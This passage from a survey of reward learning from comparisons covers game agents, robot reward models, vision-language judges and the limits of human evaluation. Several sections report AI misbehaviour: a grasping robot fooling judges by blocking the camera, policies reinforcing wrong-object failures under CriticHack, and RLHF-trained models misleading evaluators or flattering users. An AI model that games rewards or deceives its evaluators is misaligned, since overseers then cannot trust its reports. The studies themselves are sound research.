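Weak agents were another obstacle. Judges still called between 28% and 44% of comparisons a draw, most often for the pen and the house. When neither agent comes close to building a house, judges have little basis for preferring one. In the Playhouse, the imitation agent was often competent before feedback began, and raters could reward it for picking up the right object even if it later failed the task. The Playhouse team also had 30,000 hours of labelled footage, so the contest's ten hours are a weak test of what comparisons can do.

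The judges' extra questions revealed faults that a simple success check would have missed. GoUp's agent created waterfalls about as often as people did, but it chose worse locations and took worse pictures. A program could check for falling water, but that was only the easiest part of the request.

No agent had matched human performance on the BASALT tasks by the end of 2023. Agents have since become much better at Minecraft. In October 2026, *Googles nye KI-agenter fullførte Minecraft på egen hånd* (Knudsen, 2026) reported that Google's new agents had completed the game on their own. A program can verify that the game has been completed, so this success doesn't show how well agents can meet a request for something beautiful.

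### Choosing among behaviours an agent already has

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Microsoft trained an agent to play Bleeding Edge, a team combat game, in the same stages used for chatbots. Language models first learn to imitate huge amounts of text, then a smaller set of good examples, and finally train on preferences. The agent first learned to imitate 9,875 hours of ordinary human play.

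At the start of a match, players cross a small island to one of three jumppads, which launch them into the main arena. Good players take about ten seconds. The researchers wanted the agent to choose one particular pad every time. After general imitation training, it reached a pad in 56% of attempts. Further training on 300 successful human runs raised this to 89%, split fairly evenly among the three pads.

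A program then supplied the preferences. It ranked runs that reached the chosen pad above runs that reached another pad, and runs that reached no pad last. It broke ties in favor of the faster run. The reward model reused the agent's network to interpret the screen, and with about 100 comparisons it predicted over 90% of new ones correctly. A network that had not learned from human play did worse at every amount of data. Jelley and colleagues estimated that a person could make 100 comparisons in under an hour.

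The agent then practised for 9,600 episodes, about a day of real-time play, and received one reward for each complete run. It learned to choose the left pad consistently, even when the reward model was trained on only 100 comparisons. But when the researchers asked for the right pad, the agent reached it only about 40% of the time.

This difference came from how the agent behaved before preference training, not from the reward model. The agent often reached the left pad from all four starting points, but only 1% of its runs to the right pad began on the right-hand side of the island. So in half of its practice, it almost never did what the reward model would have rewarded. Jelley and colleagues solved the problem by first training the agent to imitate the 20% of its recorded runs that the reward model scored highest. After that, a day of practice was enough for the right pad too.

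The same limit had hindered agents in Montezuma's Revenge. Large-scale imitation removes much of that limit, which may explain why so few comparisons were enough. The comparisons only had to select one of three behaviours the agent already knew. The experiment provides less evidence about teaching new skills or about longer tasks, and its error-free labels described a goal that a program could easily check.

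### Where SIMA 2 gets its feedback

SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in many 3D games, using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. It is built on Gemini, the company's general-purpose model. Most of its training data come from recordings of people playing (SIMA Team, *SIMA 2*, 2025). After learning to imitate these players, the agent practises tasks whose results a program can check. The Playhouse is one of its training worlds, and a program now checks whether the agent succeeds in tests there too.

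Human comparisons still play a smaller part. People rate whether recorded attempts succeeded and compare pairs of attempts to follow the same instruction. The team uses these judgments to evaluate agents and to calibrate a reward model. For tasks that no program can check, five people rate each video, because raters don't always agree.

The reward model is Gemini, so SIMA 2 can practise in games it has never seen. One copy of Gemini generates a task that seems achievable from the current situation. Another scores the attempt from 0 to 100, using a written rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it wasted effort. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. The team adjusted the rubric's wording until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recorded pairs.

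The team tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game excluded from the agent's training. SIMA 2 at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players.

Those scores came from the same reward model used to train the agent, so they don't rule out that it had merely learned to get high scores from Gemini. A second test is more convincing because its result is visible in the game itself. In a separate run, Gemini also chose the tasks, and people then guided the trained agent through the game. It progressed much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

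In the Playhouse, people had to mark thousands more episodes when the agent improved or a new kind of task was added. With a general judge such as Gemini, people only have to check that its scores match their preferences, and the same rubric can apply to any number of tasks. But this check covers a small sample of behaviour, and the agent may later do things that the sample doesn't include. The SIMA Team doesn't report how often people and Gemini disagreed about the agent's behaviour after it had practised.

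Long tasks also remain difficult with the new source of feedback. Google DeepMind reports in its announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), that the agent still struggles with very long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checking whether a goal has been met. The agent also remembers only a short part of what it has done.

### Other game agents since 2025

Most recent game agents are trained without human comparisons. *NitroGen* (2026) trains an agent to imitate 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. According to *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), agents that work across many games mostly rely on human recordings or on practice with a reward. Its own system replaces both with new games written by a coding agent, each with a scripted teacher to imitate and a program that checks success. After training on 150 hours of scripted play, its agent did better on public tests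 than agents trained on thousands of hours of human play. The approach needs goals that a program can check, so it would not help with taking BASALT's scenic picture.

Where nobody has written such a check, vision-language models can label the clips instead of people. Schmid and Frosio (2026), in *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, used these models to search recorded play for events that people had defined as rewarding.

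*Rank-Then-Act* (2026) is closest to the Playhouse method because it also compares moments within one episode. It needs no raters because it assumes that later frames in an expert's video show more progress. NotYourRL's automatic labels also make this assumption, which is safer with an expert than with a half-trained agent. But even experts hesitate and make mistakes, and frame order counts those moments as progress, whereas a rater in the Playhouse could mark them as steps backwards.

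## Robot reward models trained on trajectory comparisons at scale

Most of the reward models described so far, apart from the one in the Playhouse, served a single task. The 900 comparisons used to train the Hopper to flip could not be used to train the Half-Cheetah to run. A household robot trained this way would need new labels for every drawer, cup and towel. Robotics researchers have therefore begun to train a single reward model on recordings of many robots doing many tasks. The model takes a video and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the table", and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed, so in principle it can be reused for a new task by changing only the instruction.

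The difficulty is labelling enough video. A recording of a skilled operator steering a robot is easy to label if later frames count as more progress, as in *Rank-Then-Act*. A failed attempt is harder to label. If the robot carries a marker halfway to the pen holder and drops it, it is hard to say how much progress it made, but easy to say that a successful attempt was better. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses comparisons to learn from failures that have no progress labels.

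### Where Robometer's comparisons come from

Robometer's training data contain 1,059,370 recordings of 21 kinds of robot and of people using their hands. (Several camera views of one attempt can count separately.) About 80% are expert demonstrations, and about 13% come from collections that mix successes and failures. A program builds the comparisons during training, in three ways:

- It pairs two attempts at the same instruction and marks the better one, such as a success over a failure.
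- It pairs recordings of two different tasks and shows the model only one of the instructions. The recording that matches the instruction wins, and the other gets a progress of zero.
- It plays part of a successful recording backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and marks the forward version as better.

None of these labels came from people comparing pairs of videos. The closest to human comparisons are the labels from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies and score how much of each task the robot completed. The program converted those scores into comparisons. RoboArena supplied 12,379 recordings, about 1.2% of the total.

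The researchers judged very little video themselves. Operators often keep recording after a task is finished, so the researchers watched ten recordings from each source and marked where the task ended. This took at most two minutes per source, or a little over an hour for the 36 sources they list, a tiny fraction of the raters' work in the Playhouse. But people had to operate the robots for most of the demonstrations, so much of the human labour had been done in earlier projects.

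Automatic labels also introduce errors. In one collection, a vision-language model had labeled which attempts succeeded. Liang and colleagues used a second such model to filter out mistakes, and this filter removed 45% of the recordings.

### What the model learns to predict

Robometer starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, an openly available vision-language model. It receives eight frames from each of two videos, always the same number, so that it can't use a video's length as a clue to its quality. It has three outputs:

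- **Preference:** the probability that the first video does the task better.
- **Progress:** an estimate between 0 and 1 for each frame of the first video. In a successful recording of T frames, the target for frame t is t/T.
- **Success:** the probability, at each frame, that the task is complete.

Training minimises the sum of the three losses. When the first trajectory in a comparison is an unscored failure, the program skips the progress loss, but the model still learns from the comparison.

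Comparisons play a smaller part in Robometer than they did in 2017, when they were the only data and the reward model was trained to predict them from its summed rewards. Robometer's preference output takes both videos as input, but the robot trains on the progress and success outputs, which take only one. The comparisons therefore affect the reward only by changing the network that all three outputs share, and the preferred video is not guaranteed to get the higher reward.

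### Results on new robots and tasks

To test the model, Liang and colleagues collected several hundred recordings at three universities, in scenes absent from the training data. For each task, they ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts. They scored the reward with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs it orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. Guessing gives about 0, and a perfect ranking without ties gives 1.

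| Reward model | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Robometer, progress and success only | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.64 |
| With comparisons and failures, but Bradley-Terry loss | 0.33 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.50 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.47 |
| Robometer trained on RoboReward's data | 0.55 |

Most of the improvement came from comparisons built without any real failures. Reversed videos seem to have been especially useful, because removing them from the full method lowered τ to 0.48, a larger drop than removing either of the other kinds of comparison caused. The Bradley-Terry loss probably did worse because it scores each video separately, so the network can't use one video when scoring the other.

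RoboReward, also from 2026, is a general model trained on about 45,000 recordings to score a whole attempt from 1 to 5. A vision-language model created examples of failure by writing instructions that a successful recording did not fulfil. The table comes from the paper on Robometer, a competing model, whose advantage is smaller on RoboReward's own benchmark. On average, the larger RoboReward was off by 0.67 points there, a Robometer trained on the same data by 0.75, and the smaller RoboReward, which is the same size as Robometer, by 0.85.

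Liang and colleagues then used both reward models to train a real robot arm. The starting policy took a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table in 20% of attempts. After about 40 minutes of practice, it succeeded in 85% (17 of 20) with Robometer and 55% (11 of 20) with RoboReward. On a longer task, putting corn in a pot and then adding the lid, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, but RoboReward didn't improve it. The team also used the reward models to determine when an attempt had succeeded, so a person only had to reset the scene. Each success rate is based on 20 trials.

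RoboReward's main fault was that it often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The attempt then ended early, and training reinforced the mistake.

### Vision-language models as clip judges

Other researchers have kept the original loop, with separate training for each task, but replaced the human judge with a general-purpose vision-language model. They show the model two images or clips with a description of the task, and ask which is better.

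Vision-language models' comparisons are useful but far from reliable. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini compare clips using three frames from each. Its answers were 69% to 81% correct on four simulated robot-arm tasks, and each comparison took about 3.6 seconds, roughly the pace of the human contractors in 2017. Policies trained on its answers succeeded in 70% of attempts on average, compared with 78% for policies trained on correct answers and 52% for policies trained by imitation alone.

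Similar error rates can harm some tasks much more than others. On three of the tasks, Gemini answered correctly about 70% of the time. Using its answers instead of correct labels lowered success by 2 percentage points at opening a drawer, 14 at opening a door and 18 at sweeping an object into a hole.

Judging from a single image is harder, since it may not show how the robot got there. Ni, Lu and Cai (2026), in *CoRe*, compared the two kinds of question on ten simulated tasks:

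| Gemini 2.0 Flash saw | Correct | Wrong | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | 41.6% | 15.6% | 42.8% |
| Videos | 51.5% | 15.0% | 33.5% |

When it did choose, it was right about 73% of the time with images and 77% with videos, so video helped mainly by making it choose more often. Liang and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini was right on only 55.5% of pairs when it compared the final frames of better and worse attempts, though declining to choose earned no credit. Robometer, which was given the whole videos, got 82.5% right.

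Ni and colleagues needed 500 labels for each rigid-object task, and their policies succeeded in 99% of attempts. An earlier method using images needed 5,000 labels per task and succeeded in 57%. Video labels were only part of the reason for the improvement, because the robot trained on the sum of the learned reward and a reward formula that a language model wrote in code. The formula alone led to 83% success and the learned reward alone to 59%. Gemini also rated each frame's importance, which helped the reward model assign credit to the right moments. Without those ratings, the learned reward reached only 42%.

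A full training run cost about $0.37 in model fees, roughly a hundredth of what the human answers for an Atari game cost in 2017.

The comparisons also helped prevent a form of reward hacking. If the program picks among candidate formulas by how often the robot drives in a nail, it can favour one that leads the robot to strike with the hammer's handle, because the count doesn't show how the nail was driven. Ni and colleagues instead picked the formula that agreed best with Gemini's comparisons of the videos, which can distinguish the two ways of hammering.

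### Ranking several images at once

A vision-language model can also rank several images in one query. A ranking of five implies ten pairwise answers, so it might be expected to teach the reward model more. To learn from whole rankings, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining image. If three images have predicted rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

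e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered four queries per round of training. The table shows how often the resulting policies succeeded.

| Feedback | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, with a written analysis first | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Rankings of three | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of four | 86% | 48% | 41% |
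| Rankings of five | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| True reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Rankings show no consistent advantage over other kinds of feedback. Each figure averages five runs that often differed widely, so most of the differences between kinds of feedback could be chance. The gap to the true reward is clearer on the door and button tasks. Katkuri and colleagues also had to try several camera positions, and they made the robot transparent so that it wouldn't block the view.

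### Asking for an answer only when it is needed

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes ROVED, which uses fast but unreliable automatic labels for most pairs of clips and a better judge for the rest. The automatic labels come from an embedding model, a network that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers that can be compared for similarity. ROVED adds up the similarity between the task description and each frame of a clip, then labels the clip with the higher total as better. This takes less than a hundredth of a second, compared with about five seconds for a large vision-language model. When used alone as a reward, these similarities did not produce successful policies.

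The program therefore checks each label against the current reward model. It measures disagreement as −ln p, where p is the probability the reward model assigns to the label. The program keeps labels with low disagreement and reverses those with p below one in a thousand, on the assumption that the embedding model was wrong. It sends some of the remaining pairs to the better judge, at most 32 from each batch of 128. The judge's answers train both the reward model and two small layers added to the embedding model, so the embedding model's labels improve too. A confident but mistaken reward model could cause the program to reverse correct labels.

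On eight simulated robot-arm tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer labels from the better judge. Ghosh and colleagues reduced the number further by starting from an embedding model already adapted to a related task, such as opening a door before opening a drawer. In the best case, they needed 2,500 labels instead of 25,000, which would take a person about three hours instead of 33 at 750 labels an hour.

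Ghosh and colleagues report no experiments with human judges, so the saving in human time is an estimate. The actual saving may be smaller, as with other methods that select uncertain pairs.

### CriticHack: whether the rewards survive training

A general reward model usually stays frozen while a robot trains on it, which is the condition that led to reward hacking in Atari. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this setup with Robometer and RoboReward. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead, a wrong-object failure, in 14.1%. Each training run lasted 5,040 attempts. The researchers then measured the results from the drawers' positions, which the reward models never saw.

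| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The policies behaved similarly on a real arm. Before training, 8.3% of 120 trials ended with the wrong drawer open. That share rose to 24.2% after training on Robometer but only to 10.0% after training on true completion.

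Two common checks would have missed the problem. One is whether task success rises during training, which it did. The other is whether the reward model can tell successes from failures. A random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time, but it outscored a wrong-object failure only 54% of the time. Wrong-object failures made up 17% of all failures, and successes easily outscored the rest, so the overall figure still looked good:

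0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85

Wrong-object failures became more common even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes. Before training, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. The other failures must therefore have averaged about 0.18, mostly because the robot achieved little. Suppose training includes the usual KL penalty, weighted by β. The best new policy then produces each attempt with a probability proportional to

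old probability × exp(reward / β)

If β is large, an outcome becomes more common when its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. With β = 1, successes and wrong-object failures would both increase by roughly a third, while attempts that achieved little would become less common.

Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict results on another task, stacking a red cube while a similar cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks mainly took the place of right ones. In one of three arrangements, Robometer gave wrong stacks a higher average score than right ones, 0.67 against 0.55, and training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two arrangements, the rate fell from 18% to zero, as predicted. The rule predicted correctly in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before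 training.

Robometer's mismatched instructions did not eliminate this fault. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to specify the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It had chosen the right video in 97.6% of pairs showing different tasks, but such videos often differ in the action or the scene as well as the object, so choosing correctly doesn't require the model to identify which of two similar drawers an instruction refers to.

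### What reduced wrong-object failures

Luo and colleagues tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Train more gently | Wrong-object failures grew more slowly, but still grew |
| Subtract the score for an instruction naming the wrong drawer | Wrong-object failures still outranked successes |
| Give no reward if any unnamed object moves | Failed, because successful attempts also nudged other drawers |
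| Train a success detector on correct outcome labels | Success rose without more wrong-object failures |
| Put unnamed objects back, then score new images | Wrong-object failures stayed close to the level under true completion |

The last remedy removes the visible evidence of the wrong action. After each attempt, the program copies the simulator's state, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting place, and renders the frames again. An attempt that wrongly opened the upper drawer then looks as if it opened nothing. Drawer success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9. Wrong stacks disappeared in the stacking arrangement that had produced them. On the real arm, the wrong-object failure rate was 10.8%.

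This needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can move the objects back, so a robot that learns only in a real kitchen can't use it. The success detector could work there, but somebody would have to label outcomes for each task. Luo and colleagues also recommend training reward models on the same action applied to different objects in one scene, but they did not test this.

### Where people still make the judgments

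In 2017, a person's comparisons defined the goal, but a general reward model relies on a written instruction, so the wording can change the reward. When the instruction was only "make coffee", Robometer's estimate sometimes stalled or fell as the robot moved through the steps. It rose steadily when the instruction was more detailed. For Gemini's comparisons, Luu and colleagues described one task as opening a safe door "as large as possible", which gives Gemini a basis for judging a door that is only half open.

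People also influence the reward model by choosing its training data. Liang and colleagues found that one set of kitchen videos of people helped the model judge robots, but another set of human videos did not. The choice of failures matters too, because the model may not recognise kinds of failure that are rare in its data. It can't detect a weak grip until the object slips.

The third place for human judgment is an audit before training. Luo and colleagues propose running the starting policy 120 to 512 times, sorting the attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and comparing the average reward of each group. Without a simulator, a person can sort the attempts from video. This takes far less work than labelling all 5,040 attempts in a training run, but someone has to think of each type of failure in advance. For example, a robot that opened the right drawer but broke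 its handle would count as a success unless the audit had a category for damage.

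## Judging behaviour that is longer or better than the judge's own

Comparing two clips of Pong is easy. It is much harder to judge an agent that works for hours, or one that is better at the task than the person watching. These judgements can go wrong for three separate reasons. The consequence that decides whether an action was good may come after the clip ends. The judge may lack the skill to see why the action is good, or the behaviour may look good when it isn't.

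### A day's work in two-second clips

Suppose a household robot has eight hours to repaint an old front door. It should scrape off the loose paint, sand the wood, prime it and then paint it. The run contains 14,400 two-second clips. In one clip the robot sands bare wood, and in another it rolls on fresh green paint. A judge who follows the 2017 instructions, and considers only what happens in the clip, will probably prefer the painting. But whether the paint lasts until next winter depends on the sanding, and even a judge who watches all eight hours won't see whether it lasts.

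Suppose the robot thins its first coat so that the paint soaks into the wood. A professional painter would recognise this as good practice, but someone who has never painted a door would see a streaky surface and prefer the clip with a thick, even coat. A longer clip would help this judge only if it lasted until the thick coat peeled.

Finally, suppose the bottom of the door is rotten and the robot paints over the rot. By evening the door looks as good as a sound one, and the video may fool even the professional. A painter standing at the door could check for rot by pushing a screwdriver into the wood, but someone watching the video can't.

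### Move 37

In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a match against the champion Lee Sedol. Leike and colleagues write that no human would have recommended its 37th move in one game, yet the move turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. If strong players had compared clips of this move and a conventional one, they would presumably have chosen the conventional one. An agent trained with a reward model based on their answers would then have learned to avoid the 37th move.

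The same players could easily have compared two complete games, because the result shows who won. AlphaGo had learned partly by playing against itself with victory as the reward, so nobody had to approve its individual moves. People who judge by regret are at a particular disadvantage here because they need to know how good the best alternative was.

Move 37 also shows why reward hacking is hard to define. A brilliant move and an exploit can both surprise the judge and earn a high predicted reward, so a judge who rejects everything unfamiliar will reject brilliant moves along with exploits.

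### The gripper in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* gives the best-known example of behaviour that only looks good. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects, and people judged it from video. It learned instead to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which can look much like grasping on a flat screen. The robot could learn this without understanding the judges, because training reinforced whatever they approved.

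Suppose an honest attempt to grasp the object succeeds, and looks successful, 60% of the time, while the trick looks successful 95% of the time. A judge compares one clip of each and calls them equal if both look successful or both look like failures. The trick wins 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% of these comparisons, and the honest attempt wins 0.60 × 0.05 = 3%. More comparisons only give the reward model more evidence that the trick is better. Online feedback doesn't help either, because it corrects an exploit only if the judge marks it down.

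OpenAI's researchers noticed this trick, so they were able to fix it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. *When your AIs deceive you* describes the general problem. People who see only part of a situation, for example through camera images, can overestimate how good it is and give the agent more positive feedback than it has earned. This can happen even if nothing in the system is trying to deceive them.

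### Why judging may still be easier than doing

Leike and colleagues base their case for the method on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, meaning that it takes less labour or fewer insights. They give an example from computer science, finding a round trip that visits every place on a map exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a trip in the worst case, but anyone can quickly check a proposed one.

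Part of the advantage comes from credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions led to a result. People who demonstrate a task or rate single actions have to know which actions work, while people who judge outcomes can leave this to the learning algorithm. Leike and colleagues therefore expected outcome judgments to allow strongly superhuman performance, which methods that depend on the user's own skill typically don't allow.

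Results from Pong and Enduro support the idea that people can judge play that is better than their own. In both games, Ibarz and colleagues' agents outscored the tester who had recorded the demonstrations. A program answered most of the comparisons, but in Enduro the agents also beat the tester when contractors judged the clips.

The contractors could do this because good play in these games is a sum of events that anyone can recognise. In Enduro, someone who plays badly can still see when the car overtakes another and know that this is good. Expert play consists of the same events happening more often, so the judge only has to recognise them while the agent discovers how to bring them about.

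The approach fails when the value of the work is not the sum of its visible parts. Suppose painting a door takes ten steps and the paint lasts only if the robot does all ten. Judges see each step as progress, so the reward model gives each one a point. One of the steps, sanding, takes as long as the other nine together. A robot that skips it can finish two doors and earn 18 points in the time a careful robot takes to finish one and earn 10, but the paint will peel off both doors.

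Go is an extreme case, because nothing in a typical move shows how much it contributes to winning. Other tasks, such as those in Playhouse, are less extreme. Raters could easily recognise an object in the right place, but they tended to penalise any mess the agent made along the way.

### The objection to human prejudgment

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that training an agent on human prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on its performance. They use "prejudgement" to mean that an expert decides whether an agent's output, such as health advice or a proposed experiment, is good before anyone has seen its consequences. They say an agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues.

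They propose rewards from the environment instead, which they call grounded rewards. An agent that teaches Spanish could learn from its student's exam results, and one that designs materials could learn from measurements of their strength. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, but an expert's opinion of the recipe is not a grounded reward.

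AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned from the results of its own games and found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, started with about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated 100 million more using a program that checks proofs.

The objection is strong against judgments of single actions, as Move 37 shows, but weaker against judgments of outcomes. A person who watches an Enduro clip sees the car overtake others, so the judgment already includes the consequence. Judges have also trained agents to play better than the judges could themselves, so Silver and Sutton's broader claim that agents trained on human feedback cannot go beyond existing human knowledge is too strong as a general rule.

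Grounded rewards also bring back the problem that reward learning was meant to solve, because somebody has to choose what to measure. The self-driving cars that blocked a motorway on-ramp were rewarded for the average speed of traffic, which is a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton propose letting the user correct the reward. A network would combine signals from the environment into a reward, and the user's satisfaction would adjust how it combines them. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning.

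This makes the judge's job easier, because the judge reacts to results instead of approving actions. A student who passes every exam but can't hold a conversation in Spanish will notice. But people may not notice harm that is slow or hidden, so the rotten door would remain a problem. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their approach doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a new lab, Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*, 2026).

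### Systems that learn to persuade

An agent trained on people's approval may learn to win approval without doing better work. Most direct evidence on this concerns written answers, not clips of behaviour, because researchers can give people questions with known answers. *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* reports that people, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes prefer a well-written answer that flatters the user's views to a correct one.

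Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reported a stronger effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for reward learning from people's judgments. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about long stories and by 18.3% for programming problems.

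This result is much weaker evidence than it first seemed. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut every story off after 482 tokens, or a few hundred words. The remaining text usually didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could only reward answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

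Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the experiments with the full story, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. True accuracy rose along with the predicted reward. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, but training no longer reduced it, so the missing text was only part of the explanation. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

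Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because people with limited time can't check a long text either. This is a reasonable defence of that choice, but it doesn't justify withholding the story from the model that had to answer, which then could not have answered truthfully. The dispute leaves open how often well-designed training produces misleading answers. But it is realistic for the experiment to include a judge who can't check the evidence, since anyone who has to assess eight hours of footage in ten minutes can't check it either.

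### Recursive reward modelling

Some results are too technical or too complex for a person to judge alone, such as machine code or a company's computer network. Others take too long to appear, such as the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem. For these tasks, Leike and colleagues proposed training agents to help with the judging:

1. People train a first agent, A₁, by ordinary reward modelling on a task whose results they can judge.
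2. They train a second agent, A₂, on a harder task. A₁ helps them evaluate its work, for example by summarising it, looking up relevant information or solving a smaller problem they have set.
3. A₂ then helps them evaluate A₃, and so on.

Their main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To compare two novels, a person would have to read both. Helper agents could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how each character develops and assess the flow of the prose. Each job is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it, so people can train the helpers by reward modelling too. For the door, a helper could search the eight hours of video and report that the robot never sanded the wood.

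The list of things to check has to be complete. If no helper checks whether the novel copies an existing book, the writing agent loses no reward by copying one. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list and another point out what is missing.

They support the idea with an analogy from logic. Ordinary reward modelling resembles the statement

∃x φ(x)

which means that there is some behaviour x that passes the test φ. The agent has to find x, and the person only has to apply the test, as with the round trip on the map. Adding a helper gives

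∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

which means that there is some x that passes the test whatever y is. One can think of x as a piece of work and y as a possible objection to it. A₂ produces the work, A₁ looks for the most damaging objection, and the person considers only that objection instead of all of them. Each further agent adds another layer of "there is" and "for every". Nearly every formal statement that interests mathematicians needs only a finite number of layers, so Leike and colleagues concluded that the method might cover a very wide range of tasks.

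The analogy depends on the person applying the test correctly and on A₁ finding the damaging objection whenever there is one. Real people and agents make mistakes, and it is an open question whether these mistakes grow from one agent to the next. Suppose 5% of A₁'s judgments are wrong, and each later agent adds 5 percentage points. If each later agent also passes on half of the errors it inherits, the error rate is 9.7% for A₅ and never exceeds 10%. If each instead increases the inherited error rate by a fifth, the rate reaches 37% by A₅ and is still rising.

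Leike and colleagues hoped to keep errors small by using several agents at once and training some to look for mistakes. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that agents and their evaluators may adapt to one another. Scores within the system can then look good while performance on independent tests stalls or falls. People can detect this only if they keep a test that none of the agents has trained on.

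### How well models judge long computer tasks

Models can help people judge long runs only if they can judge such runs well themselves. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recordings of computer work, measuring the accuracy of model judges but not of people.

Professional annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one, typically in about 120 steps across two programs. The researchers swapped the instructions within each pair to create failures. For example, a recording of someone making a logo with a pentagon counts as a failure if the instruction asks for a triangle, even though the rest of the work is competent and the finished logo looks complete. The benchmark has 523 successes and 850 failures.

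The table gives results for the harder part of the benchmark, 528 recordings that three other models had often misjudged. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two middle columns, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, choosing what to inspect | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5, given the whole recording | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
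| Claude Opus 4.7, choosing what to inspect | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, choosing what to inspect | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, given the whole recording | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

The two kinds of error affect training differently. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts and imitates every attempt the judge accepts. At these rates, failures would make up about 36% of the accepted attempts with the best judge, and about 62% with Qwen given the whole recording. Ordinary failures such as crashes would be easier to catch than these near misses. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, so newer models may do better.

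A judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot scored 49.1%, no better than guessing. This casts doubt on the assumption that outcomes are easy to evaluate, because the evidence that a long task went wrong may be visible only in the middle.

Harmful side effects were the hardest failures to identify. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted one recording in which the person did the requested work but also posted an update to a company-wide channel. GPT-5.5 recognised harmful side effects as such only 24% of the time, compared with 73% for misunderstood instructions and 78% for critical mistakes. No other judge that chose what to inspect got above about 12% on side effects. These figures understate how many recordings the judges rejected, because a judge could reject a recording for the wrong reason.

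People seem to find such judgments hard too. Reviewing the benchmark took about 3.2 hours per recording, although the average recording lasted less than 12 minutes. The researchers still dropped 327 of the 850 intended successes because they could not resolve doubts about them. They did not measure how often independent human judges agree, so the study does not show whether a person would beat the best model.

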